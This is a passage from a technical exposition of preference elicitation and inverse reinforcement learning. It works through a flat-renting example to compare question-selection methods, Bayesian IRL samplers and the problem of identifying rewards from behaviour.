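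A standard gamble can use any probability between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many possible questions. Chajewska and colleagues proved that only a few need checking when the utilities of different outcomes are independent. Each strategy's expected utility is then a straight line when plotted against the utility of one outcome, and the most valuable gamble is always at a point where two of these lines cross.

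The client who was choosing between signing for the market flat and applying for the canal flat illustrates this. The application was worth 0.6, and the utility of the market flat was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If he answers without error, asking him to compare the market flat with an even chance of the canal flat or the station flat raises his expected utility by 0.075. Changing the chance of the canal flat to 60% increases the gain to 0.08, which is the most any question could achieve, because his answer then settles which option is better.

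They tested the procedure on 51 utility functions that researchers had elicited from pregnant women. They estimated the prior from four fifths of the women, simulated interviews with the rest, and repeated this for every maternal age. Utilities ran from 0 to 1, and the model had 108 outcomes.

| Stopping threshold | Average questions | Most questions | Average utility loss | Largest utility loss |
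|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2.3–3.9 | 16 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.28 |
| Stricter | 5.9–9.0 | 16 | 0.001–0.015 | 0.087 |

The ranges cover different ages. This small number of questions was enough because most of the 108 utilities had little influence on which strategy was best. Some results were much worse than the average, though. With the looser threshold, one simulated patient lost 0.28, more than a quarter of the distance between the worst outcome and the best.

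The questions were also easier than those in a conventional interview, which matters in a clinic because patients are least reliable near their indifference point. The probability in the first gamble was on average 0.41 away from the woman's indifference point, and the average distance over 20 questions was 0.21. But the procedure treats every answer as correct, and the simulated patients never made mistakes, so the experiment can't show how much a real patient's errors would increase the loss.

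### Looking more than one question ahead

Both scores measure only the effect of the next answer, so an adviser who uses expected value of information can stop too early. Suppose the client has now said he prefers A to B and A to C, which makes A his favourite with probability 0.76. No single further answer would change her recommendation. Even if he then said he preferred B to A, A would still be his most likely favourite, with probability 0.53. Every question therefore has an expected value of zero, so she stops asking.

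A pair of questions can still be worth asking. If she asks about A and B again, and once more if he chooses B, she will switch if he chooses B both times. This plan raises her chance of success from 0.76 to 0.81 and takes 1.3 questions on average. It is worthwhile if she considers the burden of each question equivalent to losing less than about 3.6 percentage points of that chance. Repeated answers from one client may not be independent, though, so the real benefit may be smaller.

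Expected information gain doesn't get stuck in this way, but it can select the wrong question. Comparing B with C is now the most informative question about the full order, at 0.278 bits, although no answer to it could change the recommendation. Information about the favourite alone is a better guide, giving 0.12 bits for comparing A with either B or C and 0.07 for comparing B with C. But she can't use this measure to decide when to stop, because it doesn't weigh bits against the client's time.

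Boutilier constructed a case in which stopping early loses more utility. A user values two of six outcomes at between 0.9 and 1, and the other four at no more than 0.1. The six are arranged in a ring, and the system has no information about which two are good except that they are neighbours. It can choose a gamble that gives either of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability, or a safe outcome worth about 0.75. If it asks about one outcome and the answer shows that it is good, the other good one could still be on either side. The best gamble is then worth 0.95 if the system picks the correct side and 0.5 if it doesn't, an average of 0.725, which is just below the safe outcome. One question therefore never changes the decision, so a system following the one-step rule asks none. A second question would reveal the side and raise the user's expected utility to 0.95.

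To plan properly, the adviser must take into account what she would ask after each possible answer. Boutilier treats this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a sequential decision problem in which the state is hidden and the agent acts on its beliefs about it. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. The available actions are to ask a query or to make a final decision. If $P$ is the current belief, $P_r$ the belief after answer $r$, $c(q)$ the cost of query $q$ and $\gamma$ the discount factor, the value of the best plan satisfies

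$$V(P) = \max\Big\{\max_d \text{EU}(d, P),\;\; \max_q \Big[-c(q) + \gamma\sum_r \Pr(r \mid q, P)\,V(P_r)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The first option is to stop and decide, and the second is to ask another question and then continue optimally. The equation therefore determines both when to stop and which question to ask next.

In practice, it can be solved exactly only in small problems. With forty flats there are 780 pairs and two answers to each, so looking five questions ahead requires considering about $9 \times 10^{15}$ sequences. Standard gambles are even harder to plan, because the probability in each question can take any value and the beliefs are distributions over a continuous space.

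Boutilier did most of the computation before asking the user any questions. His program learned an approximate value for each type of question by applying the equation repeatedly to randomly chosen beliefs. For a problem with four outcomes, this took about three hours on a computer of the time, and choosing each question then took a few hundredths of a second. The average error in the learned values was about 0.025 on the utility scale.

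He called the results preliminary. The program usually asked few questions, but it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical ones because its value estimates were too rough. It solved the ring problem, although in some runs it asked several questions about an outcome when it already had enough information to decide. Looking further ahead helps only if the approximations are accurate enough, and a one-step rule with a sensible check before stopping may do better than a poor long-range plan.

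### Questions that double as recommendations

Even one-step calculations become slow when the adviser can show several options at once and ask for a favourite. For each possible list, she has to work out the best recommendation after every choice the client might make. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, found a shortcut, which is that the list with the highest expected value of information is also the list she should show if the client were going to choose and rent one of the flats on it.

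When the client makes no errors, the reason is fairly simple. A list $S$ used as a final recommendation has the value

$$\text{EUS}(S) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x \in S} u(x)\Big],$$

because he takes whichever option he likes most. Used as a question, the list is worth at least as much, since the adviser can always recommend the flat he picked. She may do better by recommending another flat in response to his choice. But in that case she could replace each flat on the list with the one she would recommend if he chose it. Letting him pick freely from this new list is at least as good as giving him her recommendation. No question can therefore be worth more than the best recommendation list, and that list is itself one of the best questions.

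The three flats illustrate this. After the client has said that he prefers A to B, the probability that a shortlist contains his favourite is 0.867 for A and C, 0.667 for A and B, and 0.467 for B and C. The best shortlist, A and C, was also the most valuable question. With his 20% error rate, asking it gives $0.8 \times 0.867 = 0.693$, the figure in the table above.

The shortcut makes the search much easier because each flat adds less value to a long list than to a short one. The adviser can start with the best single flat and keep adding whichever raises the list's value most. To build a list of five, she evaluates 190 candidates, and the result is guaranteed to have at least 63% of the highest possible value. Another method repeatedly replaces each flat on the list with the best recommendation for someone who chooses it. It has no such guarantee, but in Viappiani and Boutilier's later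 account it found near-optimal lists much faster.

Viappiani and Boutilier also extended the result to clients who make mistakes, using a constant error rate and a logistic model like the one behind Plackett–Luce, and gave worst-case guarantees for these cases. A shopping site can therefore show one set of products that both serves the customer and reveals their preferences. However, the result concerns only the next decision, so it doesn't apply to a site that wants the customer's full ranking, and it has the same weakness as other methods that look only one step ahead.

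### Methods without a posterior

Market researchers faced a similar problem in conjoint analysis, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a product's appeal by asking people to choose between invented products. Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004), in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, adapted the questions to each respondent. If someone's utility is a weighted sum of features and they answer correctly, each choice rules out every set of weights on one side of a flat boundary. The remaining weights form a polyhedron, and the next question should shrink it quickly.

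Toubia and colleagues look for a boundary that passes through the centre of the polyhedron at right angles to its longest axis. They find the two points where that axis meets the surface, and for each point pick a product that someone with those weights would like. The boundary between the two products cuts the polyhedron roughly in half, so each answer is about equally likely. For a question with four products, they use the two longest axes.

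This is close to maximising expected information gain. With error-free answers and a uniform belief over the polyhedron, any cut into equal halves gains exactly one bit, whatever shape the halves are. If the region is ten times as long as it is wide, cutting it lengthwise gains that bit but leaves the most uncertain combination of weights as uncertain as before. Cutting across the longest axis reduces that uncertainty.

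In simulations, the method did best when people's preferences differed widely and their answers were accurate. Toubia and colleagues also used it in a web survey about executive education, in which 354 people repeatedly chose among four programmes. Like other methods that assume correct answers, it can't recover from a wrong one, because every later question divides a region that doesn't contain the person's true weights. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (2007) describes this problem and replaces the polyhedron with a probability distribution that allows for errors and prior information.

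Minimax regret also starts from a set of possible utility functions, but it chooses questions that help make a decision. The regret of a recommendation is the most the client could lose by following it under any utility function still possible. The adviser recommends the option with the smallest regret. If the market flat could be worth anything from 0 to 1 and the application is worth 0.6, signing for the market flat could lose the client 0.6 and applying could lose him at most 0.4, so she recommends applying. She can then ask whether he prefers her recommendation or the option he could lose most by missing. Here that option is the market flat, and a correct answer brings the regret to zero.

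This "current-solution" strategy often works well, according to Viappiani and Boutilier, but there is no strong guarantee of how much each answer will reduce the regret. Their equivalence between the best list and the best question also holds for regret. The approach suits an adviser who has no data to build a prior from, or who must protect against the worst case. Its drawback is caution, because an extremely unlikely utility function counts as much as a likely one until an answer rules it out. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) applied the approach to questions about reward functions.

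A wrong answer is as damaging here as it is for the polyhedral method. To allow for such errors, Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, draw a large random sample of possible weight vectors and count how many of the client's answers each one contradicts. They keep the vectors whose counts are within a fixed margin of the lowest and choose questions that distinguish between them. They stop when all the remaining vectors agree on the best option. If the client errs 10% of the time and a wrong vector disagrees with the true one on ten questions, the wrong vector will contradict on average eight more answers than the true one, with a standard deviation of 1.9, so the true vector will probably have a clearly lower count.

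Escamocher and colleagues present this as a faster alternative to Bayesian methods and report that it recommends the best option with high accuracy and runs in real time. The two approaches are closely related. With a uniform prior and a constant error rate of 10%, each extra mistake divides a vector's posterior probability by nine, so counting mistakes ranks the vectors in the same order as the posterior. The adviser doesn't need to know the error rate to count mistakes, but counting would give a mistake between two nearly equal options the same weight as one between two very different options.

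### Constructing a question from scratch

Most of these methods score questions from a list, which is slow if the list is long. Nadagouda and colleagues calculate directly what the best comparison would look like. They use the ideal-point model, with $w$ as the client's favourite point, but they change how his errors behave. In their confidence-aware response model, he misjudges his squared distance from each option by an amount that grows in proportion to that distance. The probability that he chooses $p$ over $q$ is

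$$\Pr(p \succ q) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert w-q\rVert^2 - \lVert w-p\rVert^2}{s\sqrt{\lVert w-q\rVert^4 + \lVert w-p\rVert^4}}\right),$$

where $s$ sets the amount of noise.

Suppose his ideal flat has 80 square metres and $s$ is 0.3. He would choose 70 square metres over 100 with probability 0.92, but 180 over 190 with probability only 0.61, since both are much too big. Under the standard ideal-point model, the second choice would be easier, because the two flats' squared distances from the ideal differ by seven times as much.

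Nadagouda and colleagues motivate the model by arguing that people struggle to compare options that are very similar or very different. The formula captures this only in part, because it depends on how far each option is from the client's ideal, not on how far apart the options are. If one flat is exactly right and the other is absurdly large, the choice is as easy as possible under the model, even though the two are very different.

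Their method, Info-Synth, aims to maximise expected information gain, again written as answer entropy minus expected entropy given the client's ideal point. It places the two options as follows:

1. Put their midpoint at the posterior mean of $w$, which makes the two answers equally likely.
2. Separate them along the direction in which $w$ is most uncertain.
3. Search numerically for the distance between them that makes his answer most predictable to someone who knew $w$.

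The first two steps match the polyhedral method's cut through the centre and across the longest axis, but the third is new. His answer is nearly random if the options are too close together, or if they are so far apart that he dislikes both about equally. When there is only one feature, a rough calculation puts each option one standard deviation from the mean. An adviser who thinks the ideal size is 80 square metres, give or take 20, would ask him to compare 60 and 100 square metres. Once she has narrowed the uncertainty to 5, she would ask him to compare 75 and 85.

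The derivation optimises the two terms of the gain separately and replaces the second term with a simpler quantity to find the direction, so the resulting question is only approximately the best. The question may also describe flats that don't exist. In that case, the method selects the available pairs that resemble it and calculates the exact information gain only for those.

On synthetic data with four features, Info-Synth located the ideal point more accurately than random questions or an earlier method of constructing questions, though the earlier method was nearly as good when answers had very little noise. With ten features and a fixed set of options, the filtered version matched a full search over all pairs and took less time. These results are averages over only five simulated users.

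Nadagouda and colleagues also replayed recorded choices between summaries of Reddit posts, one person at a time. The person in the main test had compared 1,874 pairs, and two others had compared 1,010 and 837. The filtered version predicted all three people's choices about as well as the full search and selected questions much faster. In a third test, the method tuned three settings of a simulated robot's steering. A program that measured how far the robot strayed from its path replaced the human judge. The method did best in every condition, sometimes tied with the full search.

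The experiments support the claim about speed, but they don't test whether people's errors follow the confidence-aware model. Even the Reddit test compares ways of choosing questions rather than models of the answers. If people find very different options easy to compare, the third step will keep the options closer together than it should.

### Questions proposed by a language model

All of these methods need someone to describe the options by a list of features. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, let a language model supply both the possible preferences and the questions, and use expected information gain to choose among the questions. In each round, the system works as follows:

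1. The language model writes a varied set of hypotheses about the user, such as paragraphs describing possible tastes in films.
2. It checks each hypothesis against the user's earlier answers. The system discards those that make an answer too unlikely and treats the rest as equally probable.
3. It proposes several multiple-choice questions.
4. For each question and hypothesis, it gives the probability of every answer. The system combines these into an estimate of the information gain and asks the question with the highest estimate.

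The gain has to be computed in its answer-entropy form here, because nobody can list all possible paragraphs about someone's taste in films, while a multiple-choice question has only a few answers. The second term is needed to rule out irrelevant questions. A question about the user's favourite ice cream has an unpredictable answer, so it would score well on answer entropy alone. But knowing the user's taste in films wouldn't make the answer any easier to predict, so the two terms cancel and the gain is zero.

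Choudhury and colleagues tested the system mainly on the game Twenty Questions, with 100 targets in each of three categories. A second language model answered the questions. The table shows how often GPT-4o identified the target with each method.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model simply asks questions | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Full system | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| Answer entropy alone | 88% | 64% | 49% |
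| Model picks from the proposed questions itself | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| No check against earlier answers | 25% | 52% | 19% |

Checking hypotheses against earlier answers made the largest difference for animals and things. Without this check, the model kept generating hypotheses that the user had already ruled out, and no scoring rule can select good questions from such beliefs. Calculating information gain also helped, since results were much worse when the model picked the most informative question without the calculation.

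Choudhury and colleagues then gave the system five questions to learn the film tastes of each of 200 simulated users. After each answer it recommended ten films, and the model simulating the user rated them from 1 to 5. The ratings were higher than when the questioner simply asked its own questions, but the improvement was smaller than in Twenty Questions. Choosing questions by answer entropy alone gave no improvement. The advantage was clearest when the questioner and the simulated user were different kinds of model, which is encouraging because a real person will also differ from the questioner's idea of them.

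A paragraph of text determines a simulated user's answers more completely than anything determines a real person's, so the improvement may not be the same size with real people. The film test also scores questions by how much they help the system learn the user's whole profile, but the ratings depend only on ten recommendations. As with the three flats, some of the system's five questions may have revealed tastes that didn't affect its recommendations.

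## Inverse reinforcement learning as preference elicitation

So far the adviser has learned what her client wants by asking him. In inverse reinforcement learning, she instead watches what he does in an environment whose workings she knows, and tries to infer his reward function. Suppose she has his diary and the letting agency's records, so she can see which flats he could have signed for each week, what he decided, and which flats became free afterwards.

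In one week of the diary, the client is staying in a hostel and can either sign for the market flat or wait. If he waits, the canal flat has an even chance of becoming free next week. If it doesn't, he will have to take the station flat. His rewards, which the adviser can't see, are 3 for the market flat, 4 for the canal flat and 0 for the station flat. He doesn't mind the hostel, so a week of waiting also has a reward of 0.

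### Actions as options, long-run values as utilities

To compare signing with waiting, the client has to count what each one leads to. The optimal action value, or Q-value, of action $a$ in state $s$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards if he takes $a$ now and makes the best choice at every later step:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

Here $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the environment moves to state $s'$. The search ends within a week, so the discount factor $\gamma$ can be 1. Signing then has a Q-value of 3, and waiting has a Q-value of $0 + 0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 0 = 2$.

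A perfectly rational client would always sign. A Boltzmann-rational client follows the policy

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\eta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\eta Q^*(s,b)}},$$

where the inverse temperature $\eta$ measures how reliably he picks the better action. At $\eta = 0$ he acts at random, and as $\eta$ grows his mistakes disappear. With two actions, the formula reduces to $\sigma\big(\eta(Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b))\big)$. If $\eta$ is 2, the client signs with probability $\sigma(2 \times 1) = 0.88$.

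With two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry model with actions as the options and $\eta Q^*$ as their utility. With more than two, it gives the probability of the first pick in the Plackett–Luce model. It shares the limits of those models, since choices depend only on differences between Q-values, and doubling every reward while halving $\eta$ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

The new element is that the Q-values all follow from one reward function and the known transition probabilities, rather than being separate unknowns. A single choice therefore gives information about rewards the client never receives. By signing for the market flat, he gives some evidence that the canal flat isn't worth much more to him. But the adviser has to solve a planning problem for every reward function she considers.

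Economists separately developed nearly the same model, called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive it from Gumbel errors, as in the derivation of Bradley–Terry, but interpret the errors as temporary influences on the client's preferences that he can see and the observer can't. Their Q-values also account for similar influences on his later choices, whereas $Q^*$ assumes he will choose perfectly from next week on. The two versions agree in the example because he has nothing left to decide next week.

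### The first Bayesian version

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated the agent's actions as evidence for updating a prior over reward functions. They assume that the agent is trying to maximise its total reward, not exploring, and that its policy doesn't change over time. The actions are then independent once the reward function $R$ is fixed, and their posterior after observing the state–action pairs $D$ is

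$$p(R \mid D) \propto p(R)\,\exp\Big(\alpha \sum_t Q^*(s_t,a_t;R)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ plays the part of $\eta$.

The probability of an action should be divided by a sum over all the available actions. This sum depends on $R$, but Ramachandran and Amir's formula wrongly treats it as a constant. Suppose the adviser knows every reward except the canal flat's, which she thinks is equally likely to be 4 or 8. Signing has a Q-value of 3 in both cases, so under the formula she learns nothing from his signing. But if the canal flat were worth 8 to him, waiting would be worth 4, and he would sign with a probability of only 0.12. When the divisor is included, his signing raises the probability that the canal flat is worth 4 from 0.5 to 0.88. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis call the exponential form an "ad hoc choice" and probably the weakest point of the approach.

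Other parts of the method have lasted better. Ramachandran and Amir matched the prior to the problem. A Laplace prior, with a sharp peak at zero, suits tasks in which most states have negligible rewards, while a beta prior with peaks at both ends suits tasks with a few valuable goals. They also showed that the policy that does best on average over the posterior is the optimal policy for the posterior mean, because a fixed policy's expected total reward is linear in the rewards. For the same reason, the adviser in the standard-gamble example needed only the mean utility of the market flat.

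No formula gives that mean, so they estimate it by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that move step by step through the possible reward functions, sampling each in proportion to its posterior probability. Their sampler, PolicyWalk, moves between neighbouring points on a grid of reward vectors. It stores the optimal policy for the current point and updates that policy only when a move makes it suboptimal, which avoids solving the planning problem from scratch after every move.

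With a uniform prior and $N$ states, they prove that the number of steps needed grows roughly as $N^2$ if the largest possible reward shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. They consider this condition harmless because rewards can be rescaled afterwards. But if $\alpha$ stays the same, smaller rewards describe an agent that acts more randomly, so the condition also limits which agents the result covers.

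They tested the method on random decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states. One demonstrator had learned by trial and error and stopped before reaching the optimal policy, and another planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The method assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, and neither of these was one, so the test was somewhat harder than one with agents simulated from that model. The method still recovered both the rewards and a good policy more accurately than an earlier algorithm by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. In a separate test on simulated adventure games, a prior that linked the rewards of neighbouring states did better than priors that treated each state separately.

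### A joint prior over rewards and policies

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis separate what the agent wants from how it acts. They draw a reward function $\rho$ from a prior $\xi$, and then draw a policy $\pi$ from a second prior $\psi$, which describes how an agent with those rewards is likely to behave. The joint prior is

$$\phi(\rho,\pi) = \xi(\rho)\,\psi(\pi \mid \rho).$$

If all policies are Boltzmann-rational, the reward function and $\eta$ together determine the policy, so $\psi$ amounts to a prior on $\eta$. This prior is a gamma distribution, which allows any positive value. The framework could also use other policy priors, such as one on how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy.

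The probability of a recorded trajectory $D$ under a policy is

$$\Pr(D \mid \pi) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\;\tau(s_t \mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1}),$$

where $\tau$ is the environment's transition probability. The factors in $\tau$ are the same for every reward function and every policy. They therefore appear in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule and cancel, which leaves

$$p(\rho \mid D) \propto \xi(\rho) \int \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, d\psi(\pi \mid \rho).$$

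If the client waits and the canal flat becomes free, the adviser learns that he was lucky but nothing more about his preferences. Despite the cancellation, she still needs the transition probabilities to calculate the Q-values.

The integral averages over how reliable the agent might be. Suppose the adviser thinks $\eta$ is equally likely to be 2 or 0.2. If the canal flat is worth 4, the client signs with probability 0.88 or 0.55, which averages 0.72. If it is worth 8, the average probability is 0.28. After seeing him sign, she gives the lower value a probability of 0.72, compared with 0.88 when she knew that $\eta$ was 2. With a longer diary she could learn about $\eta$ too, because a careless client would behave less consistently in similar weeks.

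### The two samplers

The basic sampler uses the Metropolis–Hastings method, which proposes a new candidate at each step and then either moves to it or stays where it is:

1. Draw a candidate reward function from $\xi$ and a candidate $\eta$ from the gamma prior.
2. Solve the decision process for the candidate's Q-values and work out its Boltzmann-rational policy.
3. Calculate the likelihood $L$, the probability of the observed trajectory under that policy.
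4. Accept the candidate with probability $\min(1, L_{\text{new}}/L_{\text{current}})$. Otherwise, record the current reward function and policy once more.
5. Repeat, discard the early samples, and treat the rest as draws from the posterior.

The general Metropolis–Hastings rule compares the posterior density of each candidate divided by the density with which the sampler proposes it. Here the posterior is proportional to $L\phi$ and the proposal density is $\phi$, so the ratio is

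$$\frac{L_{\text{new}}\,\phi_{\text{new}}/\phi_{\text{new}}}{L_{\text{current}}\,\phi_{\text{current}}/\phi_{\text{current}}} = \frac{L_{\text{new}}}{L_{\text{current}}}.$$

The prior has already had its effect by determining which candidates come up.

The pseudocode in the final version of the paper doesn't match this derivation, because it also divides each likelihood by the prior density. A chain that followed the pseudocode would sample in proportion to the likelihood alone, as if the prior were flat. In an earlier draft by Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, the pseudocode correctly uses the likelihood alone, although the next line has "max" where it should have "min". The extra division would have had a limited effect on their experiments, because their prior on rewards was uniform and dividing by it changes nothing. Only the preference for small values of $\eta$ would have been lost.

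The other sampler also estimates the sequence of rewards that the agent received along the way. It alternates between two tasks, a scheme known as Gibbs sampling:

1. Given the current guess at the reward sequence, update the prior on reward functions and draw a candidate from the result. Draw $\eta$ from its prior as before.
2. Accept or reject the candidate by the likelihood ratio.
3. Given the reward function now in use, draw a new reward sequence for the observed states and actions.

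In the experiments, each reward was 0 or 1, and each action in each state had its own unknown probability of giving a 1. A uniform prior on such a probability becomes a beta distribution after updating on imagined rewards, so the update in step 1 only requires counting the zeros and ones. This sampler gives a distribution over reward sequences, which may interest someone studying an animal's motivation, but it requires a strong assumption about how rewards vary.

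### Doing better than the demonstrator

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested both samplers on two kinds of randomly generated environment. In one, each of four actions led to a different quarter of the states, with some overlap. The other was a maze in which a move succeeded with probability 0.7 and otherwise took the agent to a random neighbouring square. They averaged the results over 100 environments. The demonstrators were Boltzmann-rational, and all the methods used the same trajectories.

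The experiment compared five methods with the demonstrator's own policy. Each method's policy took the best action under the reward function that the method had inferred. The policy's loss was its shortfall in value under the demonstrator's true rewards, summed over all starting states.

| Method | Result compared with the demonstrator |
|---|---|
| Metropolis–Hastings sampler | Better in all settings, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal |
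| Gibbs sampler | Sometimes better, but not consistently |
| Game-theoretic method | Close to the demonstrator, never better |
| Linear programming (Ng and Russell) | No better on average, often much worse |
| Ramachandran and Amir's model | No better on average, often much worse |

Both samplers improved considerably with longer demonstrations, while the other methods improved less. The ranking of the methods did not change as the number of states grew.

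A policy that optimises the inferred reward can outperform the demonstrator because it leaves out the demonstrator's mistakes. The client who signs 88% of the time gets an average reward of $0.88 \times 3 + 0.12 \times 2 = 2.88$. An adviser who works out that he values signing more would sign every time and get him a reward of 3.

This improvement depends on treating the client's departures from the usual choice as mistakes. In Rawat and Rust's interpretation, he waits when he has a reason that week which the adviser can't see, and waiting really is better for him. Counting those reasons, his own choices are worth 3.06 on average, while signing every time is worth 3. Whether the same diary justifies correcting him therefore depends on the interpretation.

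In the simulations, departures from optimal behaviour were mistakes by construction. The demonstrators followed the policy that the samplers assumed, and the rewards came from the same family of distributions as the prior. The linear programming method assumes an optimal demonstrator, so some of its losses reflect that mismatch. The experiments show that the inference works when its model of the agent is right, but they don't measure how large its losses would be with real people. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis leave the design of experiments for later work, arguing that it first requires a good estimation method.

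### Rewards that behaviour can't tell apart

Even unlimited observation of the client in one environment wouldn't determine his rewards. In 2000, Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions make a given policy optimal. If rewards depend only on the state, the condition is that for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

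The matrices $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ hold the transition probabilities under the policy and under action $a$, and $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ lists the value of each state when the agent follows the policy. The inequality requires that no action leads, on average, to better states than the one the policy chooses. Any constant reward, including zero, satisfies it because all states then have the same value. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

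Boltzmann rationality rules out the constant solution in most cases, since an indifferent agent would choose at random and this client doesn't. A different ambiguity remains. Take any function $h$ of the state and change the rewards to

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s).$$

The agent expects to gain $h$ on entering the next state and loses the same amount on leaving it. Every Q-value in state $s$ changes by $-h(s)$, so the differences between actions stay the same. This change to the reward is called reward shaping. The table shows three reward functions for the client that differ only by shaping, all with 3 for the market flat and 0 for the station flat.

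| Reward for a week of waiting | Reward for the canal flat | Chance of signing if the canal flat has a 50% chance of becoming free | Chance of signing if it has a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 88% | 60% |
| −2 | 8 | 88% | 23% |
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |

The adviser can't tell from his behaviour whether he is happy in the hostel and mildly keen on the canal flat, or hates the hostel and loves the canal flat. She doesn't need to know as long as nothing changes, because both explanations predict his choices equally well. When his chances of getting the canal flat improve, the two explanations predict different choices.

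Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that for agents of this kind, shaping accounts for all the ambiguity in a fixed environment. Counting the unknowns makes this plausible. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards, but the action probabilities in each state must sum to one, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. The missing $n$ numbers are the values of the states, which could be anything. Cao and colleagues add that many popular methods in effect assume these values are all equal, which amounts to assuming the agent ignores the future, as in the last row of the table.

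Recent work has extended this result without removing the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves it for continuous states and actions, and also shows that behaviour does not constrain the rewards of state–action pairs the agent never reaches. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that the ambiguity comes from the model, not from any particular estimation method.

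Observers can often make useful predictions without recovering the true rewards. According to Rawat and Rust, the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning estimated route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. A route planner mostly makes predictions for the roads where it observed people driving, so it may do well even if the rewards it infers are wrong.

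### Adding assumptions or changing the environment

An adviser who needs the rewards themselves can bring in outside knowledge. Econometricians usually use an anchor action, which is one action in each state whose reward is already known. These known rewards supply the $n$ missing numbers, and the adviser can then compute the remaining rewards from the policy. Rawat and Rust warn that the model will fit the observed behaviour perfectly even if the assumed reward is wrong, so a good fit is no evidence that the anchor is right.

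Priors are a softer way of doing the same thing. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the complete set of rewards that fit a policy and uses priors on sparsity and rank to choose among them. Such a prior picks out one explanation, but the data can't confirm the choice, because every shaped version of a reward function has the same likelihood. Unlike with the comparisons discussed earlier, collecting more observations of the same behaviour doesn't weaken the prior's influence on the choice among these versions.

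The adviser can also watch the client in a different environment. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish ambiguity that no experiment could remove from ambiguity that comes from observing too few environments. If an optimal agent's rewards depend only on the state, adding a constant to them or multiplying them by a positive number never changes its behaviour, and Amin and Singh consider this ambiguity harmless. They prove that an observer who can choose any transition probabilities can remove the rest with a small number of experiments. Because constant rewards can explain any behaviour, Amin and Singh require the method to succeed only when the true rewards vary between states.

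For Boltzmann-rational agents with a known inverse temperature, Cao and colleagues show that two sufficiently different environments are usually enough to determine the rewards up to a constant. Two agents with the same rewards but different discount factors can also be enough. In the example, the client's behaviour at a 50% and a 70% chance of the canal flat distinguishes all three rows of the table. Raising the probability by 0.2 reduces the difference between the Q-values of signing and waiting by 0.8, from 1 to 0.2, so the canal flat must be worth 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 more than the station flat.

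Similar environments give poor estimates. If the adviser overestimates how often he signs at the 70% chance by 5 percentage points, she will put the canal flat's value at about 3.5 instead of 4. If the chance in the second environment were 55% instead, the same error would lower her estimate to about zero. Cao and colleagues point out more generally that the equations must be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the observed policy don't cause large errors in the rewards. Choosing informative environments or demonstrations is a separate design problem.

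Changing the environment works here because the reward for waiting doesn't depend on what happens next. Suppose instead that the reward for waiting is −4 in weeks when the canal flat then becomes free and 0 in other weeks, and that the canal flat is worth 8. At any probability $p$, waiting is worth $p(-4 + 8) = 4p$, as in the first row. Ng and co-authors proved in 1999 that shaping of this kind leaves optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment, so an adviser who allows such rewards can't rule them out by changing the probabilities.

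### Separating preferences from irrationality

All these remedies assume that the adviser knows how the client turns his preferences into actions. Suppose the canal flat is worth 8 to the client and he doesn't mind the hostel, but he halves the value of anything a week away. At a 50% chance, he values waiting at $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 8 = 2$, so he signs 88% of the time. At a 70% chance he signs 60% of the time. His behaviour matches the first row of the table at every probability, so the adviser concludes that the canal flat is worth 4.

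She could detect the half weight by watching him choose between two flats that both become free next week, but she still couldn't tell whether he is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5, or making a mistake that he will regret. He should sign if he is impatient but wait if he is making a mistake, because then waiting is worth 4 and signing only 3.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general result about this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and errors. The observer sees only the policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, so without assumptions about the planner, behaviour gives no information about rewards. An agent that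 acts on its best guess of the reward function can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the maximum possible loss.

The obvious reply is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Several absurd explanations turn out to be about as short as any can be:

- The person has no preferences and simply follows this policy.
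- The person is perfectly rational and wants nothing except to take the actions they take.
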